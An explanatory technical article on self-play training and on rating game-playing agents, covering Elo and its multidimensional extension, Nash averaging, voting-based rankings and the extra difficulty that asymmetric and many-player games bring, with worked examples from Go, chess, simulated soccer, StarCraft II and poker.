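# Self-play training and multi-agent benchmarks: ranking agents in Go, chess, simulated soccer and StarCraft II

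## Self-play, empirical games and the benchmark domains

Self-play trains a game-playing agent against itself, its past versions or other agents in training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for outcomes such as a win or a loss. Researchers have used self-play to build strong players of Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, and teams for simulated soccer. In this literature, an "agent" is a trained player with a fixed way of choosing moves. Because training keeps changing the player, researchers save frozen copies, called snapshots, along the way and count each one as a separate agent.

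The attraction of self-play is that the opposition gets better as the learner does. A fixed opponent soon stops being useful, for a reason set out by Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. The standard model of match results, which also underlies the Elo rating in chess, makes the probability that agent v beats agent w an S-shaped function of the gap between their skills f:

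P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where α is a positive constant.

When the gap is large, the curve is nearly flat, so an improvement in v barely changes its win rate and the learning algorithm gets almost no signal.

The flat curve is just as bad for measurement. Suppose agent A beats a weak test program in 999 games out of 1,000, and agent B beats it in 9,999 out of 10,000. Under the model, B should win about ten games in eleven against A. But over 10,000 games against the test program, A would lose ten and B would lose one, a difference so small that it would be hard to tell them apart.

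Fixed opponents have other defects. StarCraft II, a real-time war game, comes with a computer opponent at ten levels of difficulty, the top three of which cheat by taking extra resources or seeing more of the map. It follows hand-written rules, and Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, judged its strategies narrow and easy to exploit. A high win rate against it may show only that an agent has learned to exploit a particular weakness. A new game may have no test opponent at all. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, had no scripted bots or human players to compare with in their simulated soccer, so they picked test opponents from teams they had trained earlier. Once an agent beats every fixed opponent, it can be tested only against its peers, whose strength is also unknown.

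### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to define nearly all the game theory that the ranking of agents needs. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The row player's payoffs are then:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel out. Rock-paper-scissors would become general-sum if both players lost a point for every tie. The game is also symmetric, meaning that all positions have the same options and payoffs, so two players who swap strategies also swap scores. If one player couldn't throw scissors, the game would be asymmetric. The other player could then throw paper two-thirds of the time and scissors the rest, and win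 a third of a point per game on average whatever the opponent did. In an asymmetric game, an agent's score depends partly on the position it plays from, so a ranking that ignores positions will confuse the advantage of a position with the skill of the agent.

A strategy profile is one choice of strategy for every player position, such as (rock, paper). A best response is the strategy that does best against given opponents. If the opponent always throws rock, the best response is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players throw each option a third of the time.

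Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because paper beats it every time. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, is less exposed. Paper still does best against this player, but it gains 1/2 from the rocks and gives back 1/4 to the scissors, so the exploitability is 1/4. For two-player games whose payoffs always add up to a constant k, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and algorithms, average the gain over both players:

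Exploitability(π) = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂) − k] / 2

Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies, b₁ is player 1's best response to π₂, b₂ is player 2's best response to π₁, and u₁ and u₂ are expected payoffs. In a zero-sum game, k is 0.

A strategy that is hard to exploit may still win few games. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture only breaks even on average against an opponent who always throws rock, while "always paper" wins every game despite being as exploitable as a strategy can be. Exploitability and win rate are both sensible measures of quality, yet they rank these two strategies in opposite orders even in a game this simple. In Go or StarCraft II, exploitability is also hard to measure because nobody can compute an exact best response. Researchers have to search for a strong opponent, and whatever it gains is only a lower bound on the true exploitability.

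### Turning match results into a game

Go has too many possible strategies to list in a table like the one above, so researchers build an empirical game, or meta-game, instead. In this simplified game, each player only chooses which agent to field, and each agent counts as one strategy, however complex its play. The payoffs are measured from matches. The simplest procedure is to play every combination of agents many times and enter the average results in a payoff table. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) trace the approach to studies of automated bidding and pricing at the start of the 2000s in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*.

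*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) writes the full game as G = (N, (Πᵢ), (uᵢ)), where N is the set of players, Πᵢ is the set of all possible strategies for player i, and uᵢ is player i's true payoff. The empirical game is Ĝ = (N, (Xᵢ), (ûᵢ)), where Xᵢ contains only the strategies that exist so far for player i and ûᵢ is an estimate of uᵢ.

Take four invented agents that play rock-paper-scissors. Three of them lean towards one option, throwing it 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The fourth throws at random but is slow, and forfeits one game in five. A long series of matches would give average payoffs close to these, for the agent in the row:

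| | Rock-leaning | Paper-leaning | Scissors-leaning | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock-leaning** | 0 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| **Paper-leaning** | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 | 0.20 |
| **Scissors-leaning** | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Slow** | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The 0.49 comes from the paper-leaning agent beating the rock-leaning one in 66% of games and losing 17%, with ties in the rest.

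The table contains two kinds of superiority. Transitive strength is the part of skill that puts agents in a consistent order, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The slow agent has less of it than the others, which all beat it by 0.20. The three leaning agents form a cycle, in which each beats one of the other two and loses to the remaining one. Averaging each row gives a rating of 0.05 for every leaning agent and −0.15 for the slow one. The differences between these ratings reproduce all the 0.20 entries, but they predict ties between the leaning agents, whose matches were decided by a margin of 0.49.

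Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between two agents can be split this way. Each game is the sum of a transitive part, which rating differences describe completely, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues' definition of transitivity requires the ratings to give the size of every result. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that A beats C, by any margin, whenever A beats B and B beats C. Under either definition, a rating that gives each agent a single number, such as Elo, cannot represent a ring. Nash averaging and α-Rank, two rating methods based on game theory, are meant to handle this problem.

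Rings also occur among agents that nobody designed to form them. In tournaments between ten soccer teams, Liu and colleagues found that team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Counting draws for the first-named team inflates all three percentages, so they do not prove a ring on their own. But the researchers also compared the teams by expected goal difference, and they describe the results as non-transitive.

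An empirical game covers only the agents in it. A researcher who had trained just the rock-leaning and paper-leaning agents would conclude that leaning towards paper is always better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated could always be part of a cycle that the data only partly cover. An equilibrium of the empirical game is therefore safe against the agents in the table but may not be safe against any others.

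The entries are also noisy, because a win rate near 50% from 100 matches has a standard error of about five percentage points. More matches reduce the noise, but the number of entries grows quickly, since n players with s strategies each have sⁿ profiles. In a symmetric game, only the number of players using each agent matters, so two sides choosing among 56 agents have 1,596 distinct profiles instead of 3,136. An asymmetric game doesn't allow this reduction, and with four players it has 256 profiles even if each player has only four strategies.

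### Choosing the next training opponent

Self-play training schemes differ mainly in how they choose the learner's next opponent. The simplest, naive self-play, trains each new agent to beat the latest copy. This is sound if the game is transitive, meaning that any agent that beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones.

Self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors if each new agent is trained only to beat the previous one. If the first agent always throws rock, the best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, which is where training began. Every new agent wins all its games against its predecessor, so a chart of those win rates would suggest unbroken progress even though exploitability stays at 1 throughout.

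Fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s, trains each new strategy against the average of all past ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first strategy is rock, the next two or three are paper. The average then contains enough paper to make scissors the best response, and the cycle continues with longer and longer runs of each move. The newest strategy never settles, but the average, which is the procedure's output, approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors.

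*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method keeps a payoff table of all the agents so far, uses it to compute a mixture of them, trains a new agent against that mixture and adds the new agent to the table. In rock-paper-scissors, with the Nash equilibrium as the mixture, PSRO begins with rock, then adds paper and then scissors. Because the old agents stay in the table, the next mixture is a third of each, no response gains anything against it, and training can stop.

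Changing only the mixture turns PSRO into the older schemes. It becomes naive self-play when all the weight is on the newest agent, and fictitious play when all past agents are weighted equally. The equilibrium is not clearly the best mixture, though it is the obvious choice. In the PSRO paper, Lanctot and colleagues argue that agents trained against an equilibrium learn little about situations that equilibrium play never reaches, so they give every past agent at least a small share of the mixture.

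*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theory behind the equilibrium version of the method centres on two-player zero-sum games and that its guarantees do not carry over to other kinds. Filling the table also takes a lot of computation, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating matches as the part of the method that uses the most.

### The games and their datasets

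*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) contains most of the data that researchers have used to compare ranking methods on these games. It covers Go, chess, soccer and two small poker games, but not StarCraft II. StarCraft II matters here because of AlphaStar, an agent that the AI company DeepMind trained in a league, a growing pool of agents in which some train only to beat others in the pool.

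| Game | Sides | Bodies per side | Hidden information | Roles | What an "agent" is in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2 | 1 player | None | Equal | One of 7 variants of AlphaGo |
| Chess | 2 | 1 player | None | Equal | One of 56 snapshots of AlphaZero |
| MuJoCo soccer | 2 | 2 players | Who the other players are; their positions are visible | Equal | One of 10 trained teams |
| StarCraft II, one against one | 2 | Hundreds of units under 1 player | Most of the enemy's units and buildings | Equal until each side picks one of 3 races | A member of AlphaStar's league |
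| Kuhn poker | 3 or 4 | 1 player | Other players' cards | Unequal | A strategy from rounds 0 to 3 of fictitious play, for one seat |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 1 player | The opponent's card | Unequal | A strategy from the first 3 rounds of PSRO, for one seat |

The Go, chess and soccer datasets are symmetric and two-sided. Go and chess are not perfectly even, because one side moves first, but their payoff tables have a single entry for each pair of agents and do not separate results by colour.

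"Agent" means something different in each domain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. The Go agents are versions of AlphaGo with some of these parts removed. Omidshafiei and colleagues count seven such agents but name only six. The chess agents are stages in the training of a later program, AlphaZero, which learns without human games. AZ(27.5), for instance, is AlphaZero about 27.5% of the way through training. A dataset of successive stages should look fairly transitive, since later snapshots have had more practice at the same game.

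MuJoCo soccer is named after the physics simulator it runs on. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning. Players choose an action every 0.05 seconds. They move through one another, so they cannot foul. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Four players are on the pitch, but each row of the payoff table represents a team, so the data count as a contest between two sides.

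In StarCraft II, both sides gather resources, construct buildings, raise an army and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A game typically lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players see only the map near their own units and must send scouts to learn more. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes the resulting mind games, such as pretending to commit to one strategy or blocking the enemy's scouts. Each side picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which counter one another according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). Balduzzi and colleagues expect strategic cycles under hidden information and simultaneous choices, and give StarCraft, poker and rock-paper-scissors as examples.

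The poker games are tiny by comparison, but they have more than two players and unequal seats, which the other datasets lack. In Kuhn poker, each player has two chips, puts one in the pot and receives one card from a deck with one more card than there are players. Players then take turns to bet their remaining chip or pass, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins. The order of play makes the seats unequal. With four strategies per seat, the three-player version has 64 profiles and the four-player version has 256.

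Leduc poker is a two-player game with a deck of six cards, the jack, queen and king in two suits. Each player antes one chip and gets a private card. The players bet in units of two chips, see a public card, then bet again in units of four. Leduc's rules make it a zero-sum game, but the version in the dataset penalises illegal moves, so its payoffs do not add up exactly to zero.

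## Theory: when a single rating describes a set of players

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player i one number, rᵢ. Its prediction for a match depends only on the difference between two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

This is the S-shaped curve of the standard model, with α set to ln(10)/400. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to the error in the prediction:

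rᵢ ← rᵢ + η(S − P)

Here S is 1 if i won, 0 if i lost and 1/2 if they drew, and the step size η is usually 16 or 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With η = 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

Elo is convenient because it predicts results between players who have never met, but it assumes that results against common opponents carry over. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that its predictions for single pairings can be far off when that assumption fails. When every pairing counts equally, the ratings settle once each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. This can happen even with large errors in single pairings, as long as the errors cancel, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

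### The condition for an exact fit

The condition for an exact fit is easiest to state in log-odds. If i beats j with probability p, the log-odds are L(i, j) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and changes sign when the players swap places. Under Elo, L(i, j) is simply α(rᵢ − rⱼ). Going round any three players, each rating appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels:

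L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i) = 0

Balduzzi and colleagues proved the converse. If the sum is zero for every three players, some set of Elo ratings reproduces the whole table of win probabilities, and otherwise none does.

The condition is much stricter than an absence of rings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. The order is consistent, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to −1.9 instead of 0. For Elo to fit the first two results exactly, A would have to beat C only 57% of the time.

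Elo may still put such players in the right order. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, proved that if all pairs are equally likely to meet, Elo ranks players by average win rate, given enough matches. That order is correct if a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, but it can be wrong if "better" means only winning more than half of the direct matches. If some pairs meet more often than others, Elo can misorder even players who satisfy the stronger condition.

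### A ring of three Go programs

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found a cycle in the results that AlphaGo's developers had published. A version of AlphaGo with only the value network beat a version with only the policy network in 70% of games. The policy version won every game against Zen, an older commercial program, but Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. The AlphaGo versions formed no cycle among themselves.

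A 100% win rate has infinite log-odds, so it has to be clipped, here to 99%. The sum is then:

ln(0.70/0.30) + ln(0.99/0.01) + ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.847 + 4.595 + 0.405 ≈ 5.8

Clipping to 99.9% would raise the sum to 8.2, but no clipping level could make it zero, because all three terms in a ring have the same sign.

The split into a transitive and a cyclic part shows where Elo goes wrong. In log-odds, a player's transitive rating is the average of its row in the table, counting the zero against itself. This gives 1.25 for the policy version, 0.15 for the value version and −1.40 for Zen. The cyclic part is whatever the rating differences leave over:

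| Match | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Policy version against Zen | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| Zen against value version | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

The cyclic part is the same in all three matches, a third of the 5.8 total. In two of them, it is larger than the rating difference and has the opposite sign, so using the ratings alone would predict the wrong winner.

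Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, keeps the rating and adds a few numbers per player to capture the cyclic part. The smallest version, mElo₂, adds two, a and b. With ratings in log-odds units, its prediction is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

If each player's (a, b) is drawn as an arrow in the plane, the extra term favours player i when player j's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. Three players can therefore form a ring in which each has an advantage over the next, which single ratings cannot represent. Three arrows of length 1.5, spaced a third of a turn apart, add 1.95 to each match in the ring, which is exactly the amount required for the Go programs.

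Balduzzi and colleagues compared the two systems on eight programs, seven variants of AlphaGo and Zen. For the three in the ring, the predictions were:

| Result | Recorded | Elo | mElo₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo wrongly predicts that the policy version will usually beat the value version, and that the value version will usually beat Zen. mElo₂ predicts the right winner in all three pairings. Over the full table of eight programs, the error (the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and recorded win rates) fell from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with mElo₂. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because mElo₂ fits 24 numbers to only 28 pairings.

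Tang and colleagues tested how well such systems predict new games on eight datasets, including online chess, Go and StarCraft, professional tennis, and votes between language models. To check Elo's model, they estimated ratings from half of the games and used them as extra information in a second fit to the other half. If the model were right, the extra information would not help. It helped on most of the datasets, and a variant of the test led them to reject the model on the rest. Even so, plain Elo predicted the next game better than multidimensional Elo on five of the eight datasets. On chess and Go, multidimensional Elo did slightly better than plain Elo but worse than TrueSkill, a closely related system that also gives each player a single skill rating. Multidimensional Elo predicted best only on the card game Hearthstone.

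Tang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A richer model can get closer to the truth, but it needs more games to learn its extra parameters and makes more mistakes until then. The StarCraft data had 22,000 players with about 39 games each, while the Hearthstone data had 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each. A table of trained agents usually has few players and many games per pair, like the Hearthstone data, so multidimensional Elo should be more useful there than on a public ladder.

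### What copies do to a rating

An Elo rating also depends on which other players are included. When Elo is fitted to the three Go programs alone, the policy version is rated 47 points above the value version. Entering Zen twice increases the lead to 153 points, which implies that the policy version will beat the value version in 71% of games, though it actually still wins 30%. The lead grows because the second Zen adds an opponent that the policy version always beats and the value version usually loses to, and the fitted ratings have to match each program's total wins.

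Copies of a weak opponent don't distort the ratings if Elo fits the table exactly, because the same ratings then predict every match however many copies there are. Copies can inflate a rating only when Elo's predictions contain errors, because they change how those errors are spread across matches. Such errors can arise without a ring. In Lanctot and colleagues' example with the consistent order, A beats C 90% of the time. Elo predicts 78% when there is one of each player, but only 63% when there are ten copies of B, because most of the evidence on A and C then comes from their games against B, where their results are similar.

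A rating method is clone-invariant if adding copies of an agent leaves the other agents' ratings unchanged. Neither Elo nor multidimensional Elo is clone-invariant. Self-play produces long series of similar snapshots, so the number of near-copies in a table often reflects how frequently somebody saved the agent. Balduzzi and colleagues add that some training methods use Elo to decide which agents to keep, so a distorted rating also distorts the training.

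*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) used simulations to measure how near-copies of agents affect a range of ranking algorithms. The experiment added eight clones to eight agents, placing each clone just above or just below its original in every task's ranking, and then scored only the order of the original eight. Errors generally rose, and they rose most for the top three places. Some of the rise may come from spreading the comparisons over twice as many agents.

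### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a rating that ignores copies. It has four steps:

1. Convert the win rates into payoffs that are positive for the likelier winner and zero for an even match. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds. Win rate minus one half is simpler and needs no clipping.
2. Treat the payoffs as an empirical game between two players, each of whom can field a mixture of agents.
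3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game, a mixture that no agent beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly, which is always unique.
4. Rate each agent by its average payoff against that mixture.

The payoff is the win rate minus one half. The value version beats the policy version by 0.2, the policy version beats Zen by 0.5, and Zen beats the value version by 0.1. In a ring of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the margin of the match between the other two. Dividing 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 by their total gives weights of 0.625 for the value version, 0.125 for the policy version and 0.25 for Zen. Against this mixture, the value version gains 0.2 × 0.125 from the policy version and loses 0.1 × 0.25 to Zen, for a total payoff of zero. The other two programs also have a payoff of zero against it.

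All three programs therefore get the same rating. The value version has a large share of the mixture because it beats the policy version, whose heavy wins against Zen must be offset. This share does not make the value version the best of the three, since the weights are not ratings. The weights also depend on the payoff scale. With log-odds and the 99% clip, the value version's share rises to 0.79.

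If Zen enters twice, the two copies get 0.125 each and nothing else changes. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this holds for copies of any agent. An agent that loses to everybody gets no weight, so it cannot affect the others. In a perfectly transitive table, the top agent gets all the weight, or shares it equally with any agents tied for first, while in a purely cyclic table every agent gets the same weight. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that this removes the need to decide which agents belong in an evaluation, since extra ones only add computing time.

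### Objections to Nash averaging

Nash averaging only works for two-player zero-sum data. With more players or general-sum payoffs, different equilibria can give the same agent different ratings, and there is no longer an obvious way to choose an equilibrium.

Even with two players, the rating may depend on very few agents. The full version of AlphaGo beat every other program in the Go data, winning 95% of its games against the version without a value network. Once it is in the table, it receives all the weight. The other programs' ratings then depend only on how badly they lose to it, so the cycle among the value version, the policy version and Zen has no effect on the ratings.

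A small change in a win rate can also make the ratings jump. If Zen's win rate against the value version were just over 50% instead of 60%, the three programs would still tie at zero. If it were just under 50%, the value version would have no losing match and would take all the weight, and the policy version's rating would drop from 0 to −0.2. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They proved that a small error in the table leaves the mixture almost unbeatable, but not that the mixture itself is stable.

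Nash averaging can also compare agents on a set of tasks, with the tasks acting as the opponents. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari video games. It gave weight to only four of the games, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human player's scores and an agent that moves at random, it again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it gave weight to two. Most of the weight went to web shopping, the only task in which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5.

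This is the intended behavior, because an equilibrium is meant to find weaknesses. But an evaluator who has run 54 tests may not want a result based on only four of them. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the method takes an adversarial view and removes control from the user.

### Ratings from votes

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating evaluation as an election. Each task or match produces a ranking of the agents, which counts as a vote, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores from different tasks therefore don't need a common scale. By contrast, Nash averaging on raw Atari scores would put all its weight on the skiing game, where every agent scores below −10,000.

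The choice of rule depends on which guarantees the evaluator wants. Lanctot and colleagues concentrate on three. Condorcet consistency means that an agent preferred to every other in head-to-head vote counts must win. Clone consistency means that adding near-copies of an agent does not change the outcome. Population consistency means that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group does too.

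| Voting rule | Condorcet | Clone | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, approval | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland, Kemeny-Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always names a definite winner can be both Condorcet consistent and population consistent. Maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions by assigning probabilities to the candidates. For each pair of candidates x and y, the method counts how many more voters prefer x to y than y to x. It then treats these margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game and returns the equilibrium mixture.

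This method is close to Nash averaging. If every match between two agents counts as a vote and every pair plays equally often, the margins are proportional to win rate minus one half, and the maximal lottery for the three Go programs is again 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. Voting therefore changes the equilibrium little when agents are compared only against each other. The difference is greater when agents are evaluated on tasks, because every task's vote counts, whereas Nash averaging can give some tasks zero weight.

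Lanctot and colleagues also turn the lottery into a full ranking. They remove the agents that received any probability, solve the game again for the rest, and repeat until no agents are left. Agents in a ring share a level, so a reader can see where the order stops being meaningful. On AgentBench, each of the first six levels held one language model.

On Atari, all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked Rainbow first. Adding the human and random players left the order of the original eight agents almost unchanged. Lanctot and colleagues also tested predictions on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Copeland and two forms of approval voting predicted the finishing order in unseen games better than Elo did, while Borda did worse. Copeland was the most accurate rule, although it lacks clone consistency.

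Balduzzi and colleagues want copies of a task, like copies of an agent, to make no difference. Lanctot and colleagues disagree about tasks, because an evaluator who cares more about one skill should be able to give it more weight. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights, and a benchmark with ten similar tasks will favour agents that are good at them.

Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, combine voting with adversarial weights and define an equilibrium for players who can rank their options but cannot put numbers on them. Each player treats the opponent's mixture as an electorate. If the opponent throws rock 45% of the time, then 45% of the votes rank paper first, rock second and scissors third, and the best response is whichever option wins the election. For Atari, they gave each agent one of four grades per game and let an adversary choose the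 weights of the games. Rainbow still came first, whereas Nash averaging on scores had found a four-way tie. The grades do not measure how large a lead is within a quarter of the field, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

### Ratings that change with the context

Even a maximal lottery gives one answer for all circumstances. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that answer can depend on who votes. The paper groups votes from LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, by the language of the question. The lottery for all votes chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages than in others. For the pairs of models on which the groups disagreed most, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time.

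Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the win rate in the worst-off group. On the same data it spread its weight over four models, which raised the worst group's result and modestly lowered those of the best-served groups. The robust lottery also has a form of clone invariance that suits snapshots. Adding a variant that does no better than the original against any opponent leaves the weights of all the other agents unchanged, even if the variant is not an exact copy. The guarantee does not cover an early snapshot that beats one opponent more often than its successor does.

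*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents NashEval, a method that computes a separate mixture for each context, such as a question, a task or a group of users. Any one context contains comparisons between only a few agents, so NashEval first estimates a payoff table for every context, correcting for which comparisons happened to be made. It then trains a model to turn a context directly into a mixture by minimising the advantage that the best possible opponent would have over that mixture.

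Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models answering 8,742 prompts and on five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. They compared it with a single maximal lottery and with ratings that vary by context but cannot represent cycles. NashEval had an exploitability of 0.066 on the driving task (lower is better), against 0.099 for the best context-dependent rating and 0.105 for the lottery. Its lead was proportionally much smaller on the language models, where the scores were 0.380, 0.395 and 0.423 in the same order. The preferences came from three judges who were each consistent, but whose combined votes could form cycles. In a simulation with only one judge, which ruled out cycles, a context-dependent rating did about as well as NashEval.

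NashEval also avoids the sudden jumps of Nash averaging. It adds a penalty to the game, typically on concentrated weights, which makes the equilibrium unique and lets it change smoothly with the payoffs. But such a penalty conflicts with clone invariance, because weight split between two copies of an agent counts as less concentrated than the same weight on one. The two copies can therefore receive more total weight than the original would alone.

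## Theory: how unequal roles and extra players make ranking harder

Elo and Nash averaging start from a table of results between pairs of agents. This table stays manageable when the two sides are interchangeable. The 56 chess agents make 1,540 pairings, or 154,000 games at 100 games per pairing. In a four-player game with interchangeable seats, the same agents could form 455,126 line-ups if one agent may fill several seats. If the four seats have different roles, the number of line-ups rises to 56⁴, about 9.8 million, because it also matters which agent takes which seat. At 100 games each, filling that table would take nearly a billion games.

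A game with n agents and p interchangeable seats has (n + p − 1)! / (p! (n − 1)!) possible line-ups, while a game with p distinct roles has nᵖ profiles. Both numbers grow much faster with extra players than with extra agents. Doubling the number of agents in a game with two roles multiplies the profiles by four, but adding a third role with 56 candidates multiplies them by 56.

### Rating teams and rating their members

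Ten soccer agents make 45 pairings if each team consists of two copies of one agent. If teams may be mixed, there are 55 possible teams and 1,485 pairings. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* kept to the smaller number of pairings in its soccer experiments by building every team from copies of a single agent.

A table of such teams measures how well each agent plays with itself, which may be a poor guide to how it plays with others. Suppose agent A only attacks and agent B only defends. A mixed team could then beat both a team of two A's and a team of two B's. If a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, no individual ratings can represent this result, because the mixed team's rating is always halfway between the other two. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) points out a similar limit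 in an extension of Elo that rates teams and their members together. This extension suits only games that are transitive both in how members combine and in how teams fare against each other.

### Move order, races and different roles

The mildest asymmetry is move order, as in chess and Go. Every agent can play either side, so an evaluator can let each pair play both ways round. If u(a, b) is the average result for agent a when it moves first against b, and one side's gain is the other's loss, the combined payoff is:

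M(a, b) = [u(a, b) − u(b, a)] / 2

Averaging each pair of agents' results over both roles cancels any fixed bonus for moving first. The result is a symmetric zero-sum game, so all the earlier methods apply. But the average hides whether an agent is strong only when it moves first. Averaging also takes more games as seats are added, since three poker agents have six seating orders and four have 24.

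Although StarCraft II is symmetric as a full game, because both players choose from the same three races, an agent that has learned only Zerg has Zerg's strengths and weaknesses in every match. Swapping sides does not remove this effect. An evaluator can treat the race as part of the agent and keep a single symmetric table. A high rating may then reflect a strong race, or a pool with many opponents whose races it counters. Comparing agents only within one match-up, such as Zerg against Terran, avoids this problem but replaces one ranking with six separate comparisons.

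In some games, players have different actions or goals depending on their role. Omidshafiei and colleagues mention Scotland Yard, a board game in which a team of detectives hunts a fugitive. An agent trained as the fugitive cannot swap seats with one trained as a detective. The same is true of poker strategies trained for one seat.

An evaluator can still compare two fugitives by their results against the same detectives. Comparing a fugitive with a detective makes little sense, because each score includes whatever advantage the role brings. The evaluator therefore has to rank whole profiles, which assign an agent to every player, or keep a separate ranking for each role.

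Marris and colleagues rated football clubs separately as home and away sides, using results from the 2018/19 English Premier League season. In their game, one player chooses the home club, another chooses the away club, and a third bets on which side will win. As expected, the third player's ratings favour the home side. Leicester and Crystal Palace were mid-table by average results but shared the top rating as away clubs, which a single list of clubs would not have shown.

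### Why the Nash equilibrium stops being a yardstick

Nash averaging depends on special properties of two-player zero-sum games. In those games, all equilibria have the same value, and players who follow different equilibria still end up in equilibrium. Battle of the Sexes, a standard example in game theory, has neither property. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the movies:

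| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: opera | Player 2: movies |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: movies** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This game has three equilibria: both players go to the opera, both go to the movies, or each chooses their own favourite 60% of the time. Player 1's strategies get different ratings against each one. Opera scores 3 and movies 0 in the first equilibrium, opera scores 0 and movies 2 in the second, and both score 1.2 in the third. If the players follow different equilibria, they may spend the evening apart and get nothing.

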